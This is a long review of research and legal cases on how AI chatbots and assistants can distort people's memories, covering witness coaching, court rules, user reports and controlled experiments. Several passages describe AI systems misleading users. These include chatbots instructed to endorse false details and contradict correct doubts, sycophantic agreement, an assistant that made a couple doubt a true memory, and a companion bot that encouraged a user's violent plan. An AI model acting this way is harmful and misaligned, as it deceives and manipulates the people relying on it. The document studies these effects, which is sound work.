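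If a draft has a gap, the lawyer must ask a non-leading question and may not propose wording for the witness to approve or reject. Assistants routinely do what this rule forbids. When a user asks an assistant to improve her account of an argument, it will often return a fuller version and offer to change anything that is wrong. The user then has to notice each addition and object to it, which may be hard if the addition is plausible.

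A judge can strike out a statement that breaks the rules or order the lawyers to redraft it. The direction is based on experience in court and general research on memory. No experiment has compared statements taken under the old and new rules, so the direction's effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Witnesses who prepare with AI

*Witness coaching 2.0*, by the law firm Bristows, describes *R v FGD* (2026) as the first appeal ruling on AI coaching in a criminal case. England's Court of Appeal ruled in June 2026 on a rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. Partway through the trial, a search of the complainant's phone found a summary of the night in question, followed by 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, each with a suggested answer. The complainant said they had used AI to prepare for court.

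The chatbot had advised the complainant to have someone with them, because going over the night would be hard. It then offered to assemble everything they had shared so that they could see "how strong and consistent your account actually is". A person dreading cross-examination might well be grateful for this support. But a chatbot that responds this way also tells a witness that their account is strong before anyone has tested it, and gives them wording for the weak points.

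The trial judge ruled that this was coaching, which English law forbids, and halted the case on the grounds that a fair trial had become impossible. The Court of Appeal disagreed and ordered a retrial. The complainant had given their main evidence in a recorded police interview, apparently years before they used AI, and had texted friends at the time, so only the answers in cross-examination were open to doubt. The judges added that human coaching usually happens in private, whereas a jury could read everything the AI had provided.

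That last point is weaker than it looks. The court did not know what the complainant had typed to obtain the documents, and the defence did not accept that AI had produced them. A jury could read the suggested answers without learning which details came from the complainant and which from the chatbot. The judgment concerns the risk to a fair trial and does not find that the complainant's memory had changed. The judges quoted an earlier ruling that coaching can lead even an honest witness to shift the emphasis of their evidence.

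The court said all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence. It warned complainants in sexual cases that doing so could expose more of their online lives to investigators. *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), in the Queensland Law Society's magazine *QLS Proctor*, passed the lesson on to Australian lawyers.

In February, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). It proposed that lawyers who prepare trial witness statements should declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the witness's evidence. Lawyers could still use AI for transcription and spell-checking. The Supreme Court of New South Wales already requires a similar declaration in affidavits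 and witness statements.

Respondents to the consultation worried that AI might reshape evidence in ways that are hard to see, Legal Futures reported in *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026). The working group noted that many of these concerns were not new and considered whether existing safeguards such as cross-examination might be enough. In its final report, in October, the group recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. The council wants the declaration to cover the result rather than the tool, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would still have to adopt the proposal.

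Lawyers are already unsure what "influenced" means, and even routine preparation and research might count, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. But the word is useful because a ban only on AI drafting would miss the case that memory research makes most worrying. Suppose the woman from the garden party discusses the evening with an assistant for weeks, and her brother later sues her over something said there. She could write every word of her statement herself and still include the shouting. She could also sign the declaration honestly, since people often don't notice that a memory has changed.

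People without lawyers are probably the most likely to ask a chatbot for help, but they fell outside the working group's remit. According to *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* in Local Government Lawyer, the final report calls for urgent work on guidance for them.

### Reports from chatbot users

Documented cases in which a chatbot changed someone's memory of abuse or conflict are few, and none includes the evidence needed to confirm it.

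The case closest to a recovered memory comes from a woman who spoke to the Rolling Stone writer Miles Klee under the name Kat. Her former husband told her that AI had helped him recover a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him when he was a toddler. Adults can rarely remember anything from that age. He also believed that he was statistically the luckiest man on Earth and that someone was watching him, so the memory may have been one symptom of a wider delusion. The account is second-hand, and without the chat log we can't tell whether he or the chatbot first mentioned a babysitter.

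The press more often reports on conflicts between couples. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI*, the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who blamed chatbots for the end of a relationship. One husband said his wife had long conversations with ChatGPT about arguments they had settled years before, and that these conversations cast him only as the villain. A woman said her husband would not accept that his questions to the chatbot were leading. Several people said their spouses had suddenly accused them of abuse after long sessions with a chatbot. They denied the accusations.

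Harrison Dupré reviewed chat logs and court records as well, and concedes that some of the relationships may really have been bad. Nearly all of the people interviewed were divorcing, often with a custody fight, and the article mostly gives one side. An abusive husband would also deny the abuse and might also blame the chatbot. A wife who begins to call old incidents abusive may remember them exactly as before but judge them differently. Her new judgment could be mistaken, or it could be the first accurate description she has given of her marriage.

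For *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, CBS News spoke to five people who had come to believe fantastical things while talking with chatbots. One of them, Chad Nicholls, asked a chatbot for parenting advice and ended up discussing his own childhood trauma. He felt he was healing, then spent six months trying to build a therapeutic chatbot. Nothing in the report suggests that his memories of childhood changed. Another, Micky Small, believed for a time that she had lived thousands of past lives, including one as a cabaret singer in France. Her hundreds of pages of chat logs show the chatbot telling her about these lives, but CBS reports only that she believed in them, not that she remembered them.

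A chatbot can also make someone doubt a true memory. In *I'm an AI expert, so how did I get gaslit by ChatGPT?*, Lewis Liu, who founded an AI company, describes asking ChatGPT to correct the grammar of an email about a conversation he and his wife had with their son's teacher. ChatGPT rewrote the email and told him he had highlighted the wrong details. His wife at first said the new version did not reflect the conversation at all, but after reading the chat log she began to doubt her own memory. For two days the couple were unsure what they had discussed. Liu eventually sent his original draft. The doubt was brief and the stakes were low, but the same thing could happen to someone who gives an unusual account of an assault to an assistant that keeps steering it towards the usual version.

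Case reports like these cannot establish that the chatbot caused the change. The husband who blames ChatGPT cannot know what his wife would have said about their marriage after a month of talking to a friend or writing a diary. The reports also cannot show how often such changes happen. Journalists hear from people who have noticed a problem and blame AI for it. People whose memories changed without their noticing have no reason to contact a journalist, and neither do the many users who had no problem. The true rate could be much higher or much lower than the press coverage suggests.

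To show that a chatbot had altered a memory, a case would need an account recorded before the first chat, the complete chat log, including the user's own messages, and a later account. Independent evidence of the event would show whether the change made the memory less accurate. *R v FGD* comes closest because the police interview and the chatbot's documents both survive, but the judgment does not compare the complainant's earlier and later accounts in detail.

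## Experiments in which AI systems distort memory

In an experiment, unlike in these cases, researchers know what people saw, keep everything the AI system wrote, and can show the same event to other people who never use the system.

In most experiments so far, the researchers wrote the false details themselves or instructed the system to mislead people. These experiments on instructed suggestion can show how a false detail affects people's reports, but not how often users encounter one. To find that out, researchers have to study spontaneous suggestion, in which an assistant introduces a detail without being told to mislead, as the one in the garden-party chat did when it asked about shouting.

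### A chatbot that approved wrong answers

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiment on whether talking to a language model can create false memories. Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop, then played Pac-Man as a distraction. The researchers divided them into four groups of 50.

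The control group skipped the questioning. Another group filled in an online form with 25 yes/no questions, five of them misleading. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Like Loftus's question about the barn, it presupposed something false. The other two groups answered the same 25 questions in a chat with what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. One version followed a fixed script regardless of the answers, while the other used the language model GPT-4 to comment on them.

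Everyone then rated whether they had seen various things in the video, on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards "yes" on one of the five false details. A week later, 194 of the 200 people retook the test.

| Group | False details accepted on the first day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
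| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Each figure is the average share of the five details that people accepted, so 36.4% means about 1.8 details per person. It does not mean that 36.4% of people were misled, although the paper sometimes words it that way.

The small first-day difference between the form and the scripted chatbot could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that a chat format does harm by itself. The GPT-4 chatbot asked the same questions as the scripted one, but people accepted about half a detail more with it, probably because of its comments. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus, who worked on the study, said, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them".

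The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make those comments. When someone accepted a false detail, it had to reply that the answer fitted the evidence, and it usually had to confirm the event in detail as well. For example, when one person agreed that there was a camera where the robbers left their car, the chatbot said this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces, and called the person's attention to detail "commendable".

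The chatbot also rejected correct doubts. Another person, asked about "the robber with the tattoo", was not sure any robber had one. None did, but the chatbot replied that the person's doubt did not match its records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The person later reported seeing a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues attribute their result partly to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The exchange about the camera looks like sycophancy, but in the exchange about the tattoo, the chatbot contradicted a user who was right. A sycophantic assistant would probably have accepted the user's doubt. Since the experiment did not test the two kinds of comment separately, its result may overstate the harm that sycophancy alone would do.

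The finding on confidence is also weaker than it looks. The GPT-4 group scored about twice as high as the control group for confidence in false memories. The scale ran from 0 to 3, and any false memory that counted scored at least 1, yet the control group averaged 0.475, so the average must include zeros for people who had no false memories. A group with more false memories would therefore score higher even if its members were no surer of each one.

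Chan and colleagues suggest that chatbot-induced false memories were more stable, because their number barely changed over the week while it rose in the other two groups. The other groups may also have partly caught up, as the gap between the GPT-4 group and the control group shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. The first day's test may have contributed to this. It asked everyone whether they had seen a tattoo, and a week later some of the control group may have remembered the tattoo but not where they had come across it.

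None of this shows how often ordinary assistants mislead people. The researchers gave the chatbot its misleading questions and told it to approve the wrong answers, and no group talked to a version of GPT-4 that replied neutrally. But someone could build such a chatbot without meaning any harm. If an investigator wrongly believed that the robbers came by car, they would include the question about the car in good faith, and the chatbot would judge witnesses' answers by that false belief.

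### Conversations, summaries and pictures

A later experiment by the same group included honest chatbots. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read a summary by the language model GPT-4o, others discussed the article with it, and a control group did neither. In both the summaries and the discussions, the model either kept to the facts or mixed false points in with true ones. Everyone then answered questions about whether 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

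People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. Those who had talked to the honest chatbot did better, which suggests that the false content, rather than discussing the article with a machine, impaired memory. The paper's abstract states that misleading summaries also increased false memories. However, Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

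A conversation may mislead people more than a summary because it can return to a false point several times and get the user to comment on it. In the burglary-film experiment by Zaragoza and Mitchell, repetition alone made people surer of suggested details. But people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less sure of their memories than people in the other groups that used the model, perhaps because they noticed that the chat and the article disagreed. If so, a user might suddenly feel doubt after a long chat because the assistant has introduced a false detail, but the assistant could also have made her doubt a true memory, as happened to Lewis Liu and his wife.

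AI systems can also change the pictures people use to remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs, including holiday views, politicians and a wedding. After two minutes of Pac-Man, people saw either the same photographs, a set in which AI had edited 12 of them, or five-second AI videos made from one of those two sets, depending on their group. The edits included changing a woman's expression and adding a military vehicle. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs.

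The control group, who saw the same photographs twice, answered 18.9% of the questions about those 12 photographs wrongly. People who saw the edited photographs got 31.4% wrong, and those who saw videos made from them got 38.7% wrong. People who saw videos of the unedited photographs got 23.7% wrong, which was not clearly different from the control group. False memories also did not differ significantly between the edited photographs and the videos made from them, so editing the photographs mattered more than turning them into videos.

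All the participants knew that the second set of pictures had been filtered, and the pictures were labeled as filtered, but nobody told them what had changed. They may have remembered a smiling bride but forgotten which version of the picture she was in, which is a failure of source monitoring.

Phones already have tools that remove strangers from the background of a photograph. The woman who wants to know whether anyone was watching when she argued with her brother might look for a picture of the garden. If her phone has removed two of the guests, the picture will look like independent evidence that nobody was there.

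### Errors that nobody requested

We can learn little about spontaneous suggestion from the experiments described so far. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) examined it directly by asking AI systems to summarize a short video and counting the mistakes. The team, from Georgetown University and the University of Washington, then ran a separate experiment on how a mistaken summary affects people who have seen the video.

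According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers used two 25-second animated clips of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The clips were almost identical, except that one showed a stop sign and the other a yield ("give way") sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times. The researchers asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

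Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. Twelve added things that were not in the video, such as extra vehicles and pedestrians. On average, the summaries left out about half of the central details, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit anyone. One stated that the pedestrian had not stepped into the road.

These are striking failures at a simple task, but the rates will not hold for AI summaries in general. The clips showed essentially one event, and Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model that Google released in 2025. Asking for 300 words about 25 seconds of animation may also have encouraged padding. These systems also misreported a record they had been given, whereas an assistant helping the woman remember the party has no record of it.

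For the memory experiment, people watched one of the clips and came back one or two days later to read a summary. They then took a test of 12 two-choice questions. The key question was which sign the car had approached. Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. Nearly everyone (96.6%) remembered whether it was day or night, so people had not simply forgotten the video.

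The conclusion in Neuroscience News's *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) that such summaries can "rewrite" memory goes a little beyond what the experiment shows. Everyone read a summary, so we don't know how people would have done without one. McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection to the earlier misinformation experiments also applies, because someone who never noticed the sign would have followed the summary without any change in memory. The gap of nearly 39 percentage points therefore combines the harm done by the wrong summaries, the help given by the right ones, and some people's willingness to trust what they had just read. McCloskey and Zaragoza's test, which leaves out the misleading answer, would help to settle whether memory changed.

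The distinction may not matter much to a police officer or a court, since a witness who names the wrong sign is wrong either way. It matters more to an assistant trying to correct its own mistake, because a correction can bring back a memory only if it still exists.

The two parts of the study also looked at different errors. The most serious mistake in the AI summaries was leaving out the collision. The memory experiment tested a substitution, which the researchers introduced by editing AI-written summaries to name the wrong road sign. People who have watched a car hit someone would probably notice if a summary left that out, but a changed road sign is easy to miss. The study shows that AI summaries can contain many unrequested errors and that a plausible error can change what people report, but it does not show how often the errors that AI systems make spontaneously have that effect.

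Spontaneous AI errors have also appeared in police reports outside the laboratory. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a 2024 memo from the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, about Draft One, a program that writes police reports. One of the program's reports had wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. The office stopped accepting police narratives written with AI. An officer is unlikely to believe that they were somewhere they never went, but an invented remark by a suspect would be much harder to spot.

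### Labels and checks

Labels and disclaimers about AI did not protect people from misleading material in these studies. Sim and colleagues told some participants that their summary came from AI and others that a person had written it. According to Neuroscience News, the misleading summaries did as much harm under either label, and people's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference. The label on the edited photographs did not prevent false memories either. An Australian study described in Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?* found that a disclaimer like those on real AI products did not change how much a biased AI-written article influenced people, although the study measured their reasoning and not their memory.

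A general warning probably fails because it gives people nothing specific to check. Someone who reads "AI can make mistakes" above mostly accurate text still has to work out which sentence is wrong.

Asking people to look for errors seems to work better. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. As safeguards, the researchers tested asking people to search the report for errors and showing them footage from an officer's body camera.

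The journal article calls both safeguards "largely effective". The same team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, calls the protection "partial". Both can be true if the safeguards removed much but not all of the harm. The benefit of searching for errors fits the older finding by Greene, Flynn and Loftus that people resist misleading text better when a warning makes them read it more slowly.

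Someone using an assistant to remember an event could normally use only the search for errors. The woman has no footage of the garden, but she can compare any later summary with her first message, which is still in the chat and was written before the assistant had suggested anything. The comparison would show that the assistant was the first to mention shouting, but not whether her brother shouted.

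People can be on guard only if they know which texts to doubt. Criminal Legal News reports that some police departments cannot tell which of their reports AI helped to write, because officers paste the AI drafts into official documents. Individual users also have trouble telling which of their own writing AI helped to produce.

### Forgetting whose words they were

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people remember which ideas and sentences they produced with a chatbot and which they produced alone. They asked 184 people to think of short solutions to problems such as ocean plastic waste, then write a sentence explaining each one. Participants had a chatbot's help with the idea, the sentence, both or neither. About a week later, they saw 40 of these sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they had to say whether the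 idea and the wording had come from working alone or with AI.

People identified the source of an idea most accurately when they had done everything themselves. When the idea came from working with AI and the person wrote the sentence alone, the odds of identifying the idea's source correctly were 95% lower. They were 86% lower when the idea was the person's own and AI helped with the sentence. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so if people were right nine times in ten about work they had done alone, they would be right about three times in ten in the first case and between five and six times in ten in the second. Using AI for both steps led to less confusion than these mixed cases would suggest. People also overestimated their accuracy.

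Both mixtures occur when someone uses an assistant to remember. If the woman writes that things "got heated" and the assistant expands this into a fuller sentence, the idea is hers and the wording is partly the assistant's. If the assistant suggests there was shouting and she describes it in her own words, the idea is the assistant's, but the description would feel like her own work since she did most of it. Ideas were hardest to trace in the experiment when they were mixed in this second way.

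The comparison is limited because people in this experiment were trying to remember who had helped with an idea about plastic waste, not whether an event had happened. Forgetting the source of a detail removes one protection against a false memory but doesn't create the memory. Someone could forget that the assistant first mentioned the shouting and still reject that detail because she remembers the argument clearly.

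The philosopher Lucy Osler takes the idea of mixed authorship further in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025). Osler argues that people should think less about AI systems hallucinating at them, by giving them false information, and more about how people can come to hallucinate with AI. The argument rests on distributed cognition, the view that thinking can be spread across a person and their tools. In the standard example, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease. He writes what he needs to know in a notebook and looks it up there, much as other people look things up in memory. If someone writes a wrong address in the notebook, Otto misremembers it, although nothing new has gone wrong in his head.

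Osler describes two ways a false memory or a distorted life story can develop when a person uses an AI system. The AI may introduce an error into a process the person relies on, or the person may bring a mistaken idea that the AI accepts, supports and builds on. Osler's example of support for a user's own delusion is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II and received encouragement, which a notebook could not have given him. Osler argues that chatbots are unusually seductive because they serve as a tool for thinking and also seem like another person who shares the user's view of reality.

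Critics of distributed cognition, such as the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, object that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. On their view, the woman does the remembering and the assistant merely influences her. The dispute matters for theories of mind, but an assistant's designer doesn't need to settle it, since both sides can accept that the woman and the assistant produced the account together. Osler's second route is more useful here because it implies that an assistant could help distort a memory without originating a false statement. A check that looked only for details the assistant had added would miss this. The prediction is plausible, given how approval affected people's invented answers in the forced-confabulation experiments, but Osler's argument is philosophical and provides no data on how often this happens.

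### Comparing the designs

The experiments differ in what people had to remember and in who decided that they would meet a false detail.

| Study | What people had to remember | How false details reached them | Time of the memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A robbery video | Misleading questions from the researchers, which one chatbot reinforced on instruction | The same day and a week later |
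| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, on chatbots | An article | A chatbot or summary set up to mislead | The same session |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, on pictures | 24 photographs | AI edits that the researchers chose | The same session |
| Sim and colleagues | An animated accident | AI-written summaries that the researchers edited | One or two days after the video |
| Spearing and colleagues | A written account of a police incident | An AI-generated report containing errors | After reading the report, a day after the account |
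| Zindulka and colleagues | Who had helped with their ideas and sentences | No false details | About a week later |

*Slip Through the Chat* is the clearest test of intended misinformation, since it was designed to imitate a malicious chatbot. Sim and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues were interested in accidental errors, but they still controlled which people read a false version, so they could conclude that the errors caused the difference between groups. Because of this control, none of the experiments measured the effect of what an assistant suggests when it talks freely with people.

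The MIT Media Lab, summarizing the MIT studies, describes AI systems as having an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". The studies in the table do not support "unprecedented", because none of them compared an AI system with a human interviewer who asked the same questions and gave the same feedback. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of this kind, in which a social robot that gave people false information before a memory test influenced them about as much as a person did. Similarly, Sim and colleagues found that it made no difference whether people thought a human or a machine had written the summary. Assistants may be new more in how many people use them, and for how long, than in the strength of any one suggestion.

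None of these experiments tested the kind of personal memory that matters to the woman in the garden. Zindulka and colleagues came closest, because people had to remember something they had done themselves, but it was a writing exercise from the week before. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, the researchers supplied the photographs, and the paper leaves the effects of people editing their own pictures to future work. It cites an older experiment in which half the participants came to remember, at least in part, an event shown in a faked photograph of their own childhood. Those participants also went through three interviews with guided imagery, so the result can't be attributed to the photograph alone. The review *AI-Generated Media and the Erosion of Trust in Legal Settings* found no research that directly examined whether generative AI could distort people's memories and lead them to make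 false confessions.

A memory of one's own life could be easier or harder to change than a memory of a robbery seen on video. A woman recalling an argument with her brother may immediately reject a suggestion that does not sound like him. But the argument may be years old, and a suggestion that fits her idea of him will seem more likely to be true than a suggestion that a stranger in a video had a tattoo.

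## Trials of chatbots and language models as interviewers

Other researchers have built chatbots to help witnesses remember. They have compared these chatbots with questionnaires, human interviewers and no help at all. The trials with adults mostly measured how much people recalled, while those with children also examined the questions the chatbots asked.

### Chatbots with a script

Minhas and colleagues tested a chatbot much simpler than today's assistants. It followed a script based on the cognitive interview, asking people to think back to the scene and report everything they could. It also used keywords from their answers in cued invitations, such as "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike."

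The researchers showed 127 adults a video, just under two minutes long, in which a man hints that he will support a colleague's promotion if she goes on a date with him. People then typed an account as if they were the woman. One group answered a single open question. Two more groups answered that question and then fixed follow-ups, one group in a questionnaire and the other in a chat. The last group used the full chatbot, which based its follow-ups on what they had written. The table gives averages per person.

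| Tool | Correct items | Descriptive details | Incorrect items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single open question | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Chat with fixed follow-ups | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Full chatbot | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

For correct items, the full chatbot's lead was statistically significant only over the single open question, and the chatbot may have done no better than the questionnaire, although the paper concludes that it drew out more correct information than the other tools. The result for descriptive details, such as what someone looked like, is firmer. Because the two chats differed only in their follow-ups, this result is good evidence that adults respond well to prompts that use their own words. The gain was about two details, and participants were describing a video they had just watched.

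The trial provides little evidence about users who type very little, because the researchers excluded people who answered the first question with a single sentence. The woman in the garden-party chat might have been excluded. The trial's funding came from a company acting on behalf of Spot, a related chatbot that one of the three researchers helped create, although the team had registered its plans in advance.

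A chatbot can also affect what people remember later. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) showed 90 adults a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, 30 answered a short series of questions from an interviewer, 30 answered similar questions from the ChatCharlie chatbot, and 30 gave no account. A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone in person.

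In that later interview, the ChatCharlie group recalled 57 correct details on average. People who had first spoken to an interviewer recalled 52, and those who had given no early account recalled 38. The accuracy rates were 89%, 90% and 85%, respectively. According to the paper's text, both kinds of early account reduced the number of invented details, but its table gives averages of 0.9 after ChatCharlie, 1.6 after an interviewer and 0.7 after no early account.

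The benefit probably came from the early attempt to remember, as it did with the Self-Administered Interview. No group wrote an account alone, so the trial cannot show whether a chatbot helps more than pen and paper. ChatCharlie asked a fixed series of questions, some closed, and did not discuss the answers as an assistant would. Dando and Adam mention an AI version only as a future possibility.

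Typing an account instead of speaking it seems to do little harm. Adam (2025), in *Chatbots and the Initial Account Interview for Gathering Eyewitness Information*, found that typed and spoken accounts did not differ in accuracy or in the number of right and wrong details, though they did differ in invented details. When an interviewer questioned them a week later, people who had used the chatbot ChatCharlie found it easier to admit gaps in their memory. People may feel less pressure to have an answer when a program shows no reaction. Right after their first accounts, people who had spoken to an interviewer were more confident in their memories than ChatCharlie users (3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8), but confidence did not predict accuracy.

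An assistant that responds warmly to each detail could lose this advantage. Milne and May, who study police interviewing, write in The Conversation that in their ongoing research, AI systems that validate and elaborate on people's accounts have made recall less accurate. They give no figures, but the finding agrees with the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which a chatbot that commented on answers harmed recall more than one with a fixed script. The question is becoming a practical one for police. Milne and May list initial witness interviews among the jobs chatbots could in theory take on, and in June 2026 the British government launched a centre to speed up police use of AI in England and Wales.

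### Writing a statement with GPT-4

Most people who want help with a memory will open an ordinary assistant rather than a chatbot designed for witnesses. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied how people might use an ordinary assistant this way. They showed 28 people a silent, 36-second security video of an apparent shop robbery. Someone in a helmet comes in, people fall, and a yellow liquid spills, too quickly for viewers to tell exactly what is happening.

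After 15 minutes, participants wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Thirteen used it with its default settings. The other 15 used a guided version, which was instructed to ask open questions about details the person had already mentioned. If someone mentioned a car, it might ask what colour the car was, but not whether it was red. The instructions were adapted from guidance for investigators.

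An hour later, everyone answered 50 questions about the video with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The default group averaged 24.23 correct answers and the guided group 24.20. A person who answered yes or no at random would average 25, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference between the groups.

The guided group did seem better at judging their own memories. Those who felt clear about the event tended to score higher on the test, with a correlation of 0.55 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the default group, people who felt clear about the event did not reliably score higher, but they were more likely to rate GPT-4's output as accurate (a correlation of 0.66) and to judge the intruder harshly.

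This result is encouraging for guided questions, because a user who can tell which of her memories are good can say so. But with 15 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.8, and the paper reports no test of whether the two groups' correlations differ. Nobody wrote a statement without GPT-4, so the study cannot show whether either version helped or harmed memory.

The paper's interviews with participants are more informative. People could use GPT-4 however they liked. Some submitted a statement it had written in full, while others edited its text, copied parts of it, or wrote everything themselves and asked it to improve the structure or language.

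Some people in the default group built on what they already remembered. One told GPT-4 that people had fallen to the ground and asked for help recalling more. GPT-4 asked whether the people had fallen together or one by one, and what they were lying on. The participant thought they would have forgotten these details working alone.

Other participants wanted GPT-4 to tell them what they had missed. It had not seen the video, so it could only suggest things that robberies often involve. It asked one participant whether an accomplice had acted as a lookout. The participant welcomed questions like this for raising things they had overlooked. But the question also introduces a new person while the witness is looking for gaps to fill.

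One participant avoided this risk by asking GPT-4 for tips on recalling an event, getting a list of topics such as the setting and the time, and then writing the account alone. Two others used GPT-4 only for help with the writing. One of them did not understand how it could help with remembering, since it had not seen the video.

Participants caught some of the details GPT-4 invented. One noticed that GPT-4 had added voices to the silent video and got it to correct the text. Participants found plausible additions, such as the number of people or the colour of their clothes, harder to judge. One suspected that GPT-4 had added details but was not sure enough of their own memory to correct them. Another assumed they were right because GPT-4 had not told them they were wrong.

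Guided questions also carried a risk. One participant praised GPT-4 for not asking about things that did not exist, but also described changing "it is possible a person fell" to "a person wearing black pants fell". The pants may well have been black, but the new sentence omits the witness's doubt about whether anyone fell. The paper's participant numbers do not always match its groups (it quotes a participant 29, though there were only 28), so these quotations are better evidence of what people do with an assistant than of which version led them to do it.

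### Questions for child witnesses

Researchers who study child interviews have counted the types of question that models ask, as they do for human interviewers. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, 78 children aged six to eight watched a short video of a man and a child doing things such as chatting or taking photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 then interviewed 40 of the children through a researcher, who read out its questions and typed in their answers. University students with no interview training interviewed the other 38. The model and the students had almost identical instructions, including "Please try to always use open questions".

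Neither the model nor the students followed that instruction well. Closed questions made up 63% of the model's questions and 58% of the students', a difference that could be due to chance. Only one of the model's 435 questions was fully open, compared with 27 of the students' 872. With directive questions included, recommended types made up an average of 29% of the model's questions and 27% of the students'.

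The model asked about 11 questions per child and the students asked 23, yet children gave both about the same number of different correct details (8.5 to the model and 7.5 to the students). The model got about twice as many details per question, which may be partly because the first questions in an interview tend to collect the easiest details and the model usually stopped soon after the child had said something about the video. Children in both groups reported only about a tenth of what the videos contained, so there was plenty left to ask about. The typing also gave children more time to think, with 8.6 seconds between an answer and the next question, compared with 3.5 seconds for the students. Sun and colleagues suggest that these pauses helped the children remember, in which case the model's results were partly due to the delay.

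Recommended questions drew out an average of 1.6 correct details, compared with 1.0 for other questions. They also drew out slightly more incorrect details (0.18 compared with 0.12), so about nine in ten details were correct with either kind of question. The type of question affected how much the children said more than how accurate they were. The children were cooperative and were describing a video they had just seen.

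The follow-up paper *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) reports two experiments comparing people with a language model that the abstract does not name. In the first, either the model or a person came up with the rapport-building questions, and every child then answered the same questions about an event. Children who got the model's questions talked more and later recalled the event more accurately, although children liked both kinds of interviewer equally. The extra talking may have given them practice at answering in detail, which is also the purpose of the practice narrative in the NICHD protocol.

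In the second experiment, everyone got the same introductory questions, and either the model or a trained interviewer came up with the questions about the event. The model asked fewer questions and used fewer open prompts. It elicited more correct details per question, but the children also made more errors about central parts of the event. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary from a European crime-prevention institute, concludes that AI tools should complement trained interviewers rather than replace them.

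### One question or a whole interview

Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, tested language models on single questions and on whole interviews. For the single questions, they prepared 100 short excerpts from interviews about suspected child abuse. One ends with the child saying, "Well that one time with John." Sixty psychologists, 60 people without a background in psychology and two language models then wrote the question they would ask next. The models were GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, a Meta model that researchers can run on their own computers.

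The models first worked from the same instructions as the people. The researchers then rewrote the models' instructions, with less explanation of the question types and more direct examples of good and bad questions.

| Who wrote the questions | Invitations | Directive questions | Option-posing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 5.4% | 59.3% | 31.4% |
| People without a psychology background | 4.7% | 54.5% | 36.9% |
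| GPT-4, same instructions | 10.2% | 47.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 2, same instructions | 0.5% | 16.3% | 74.1% |
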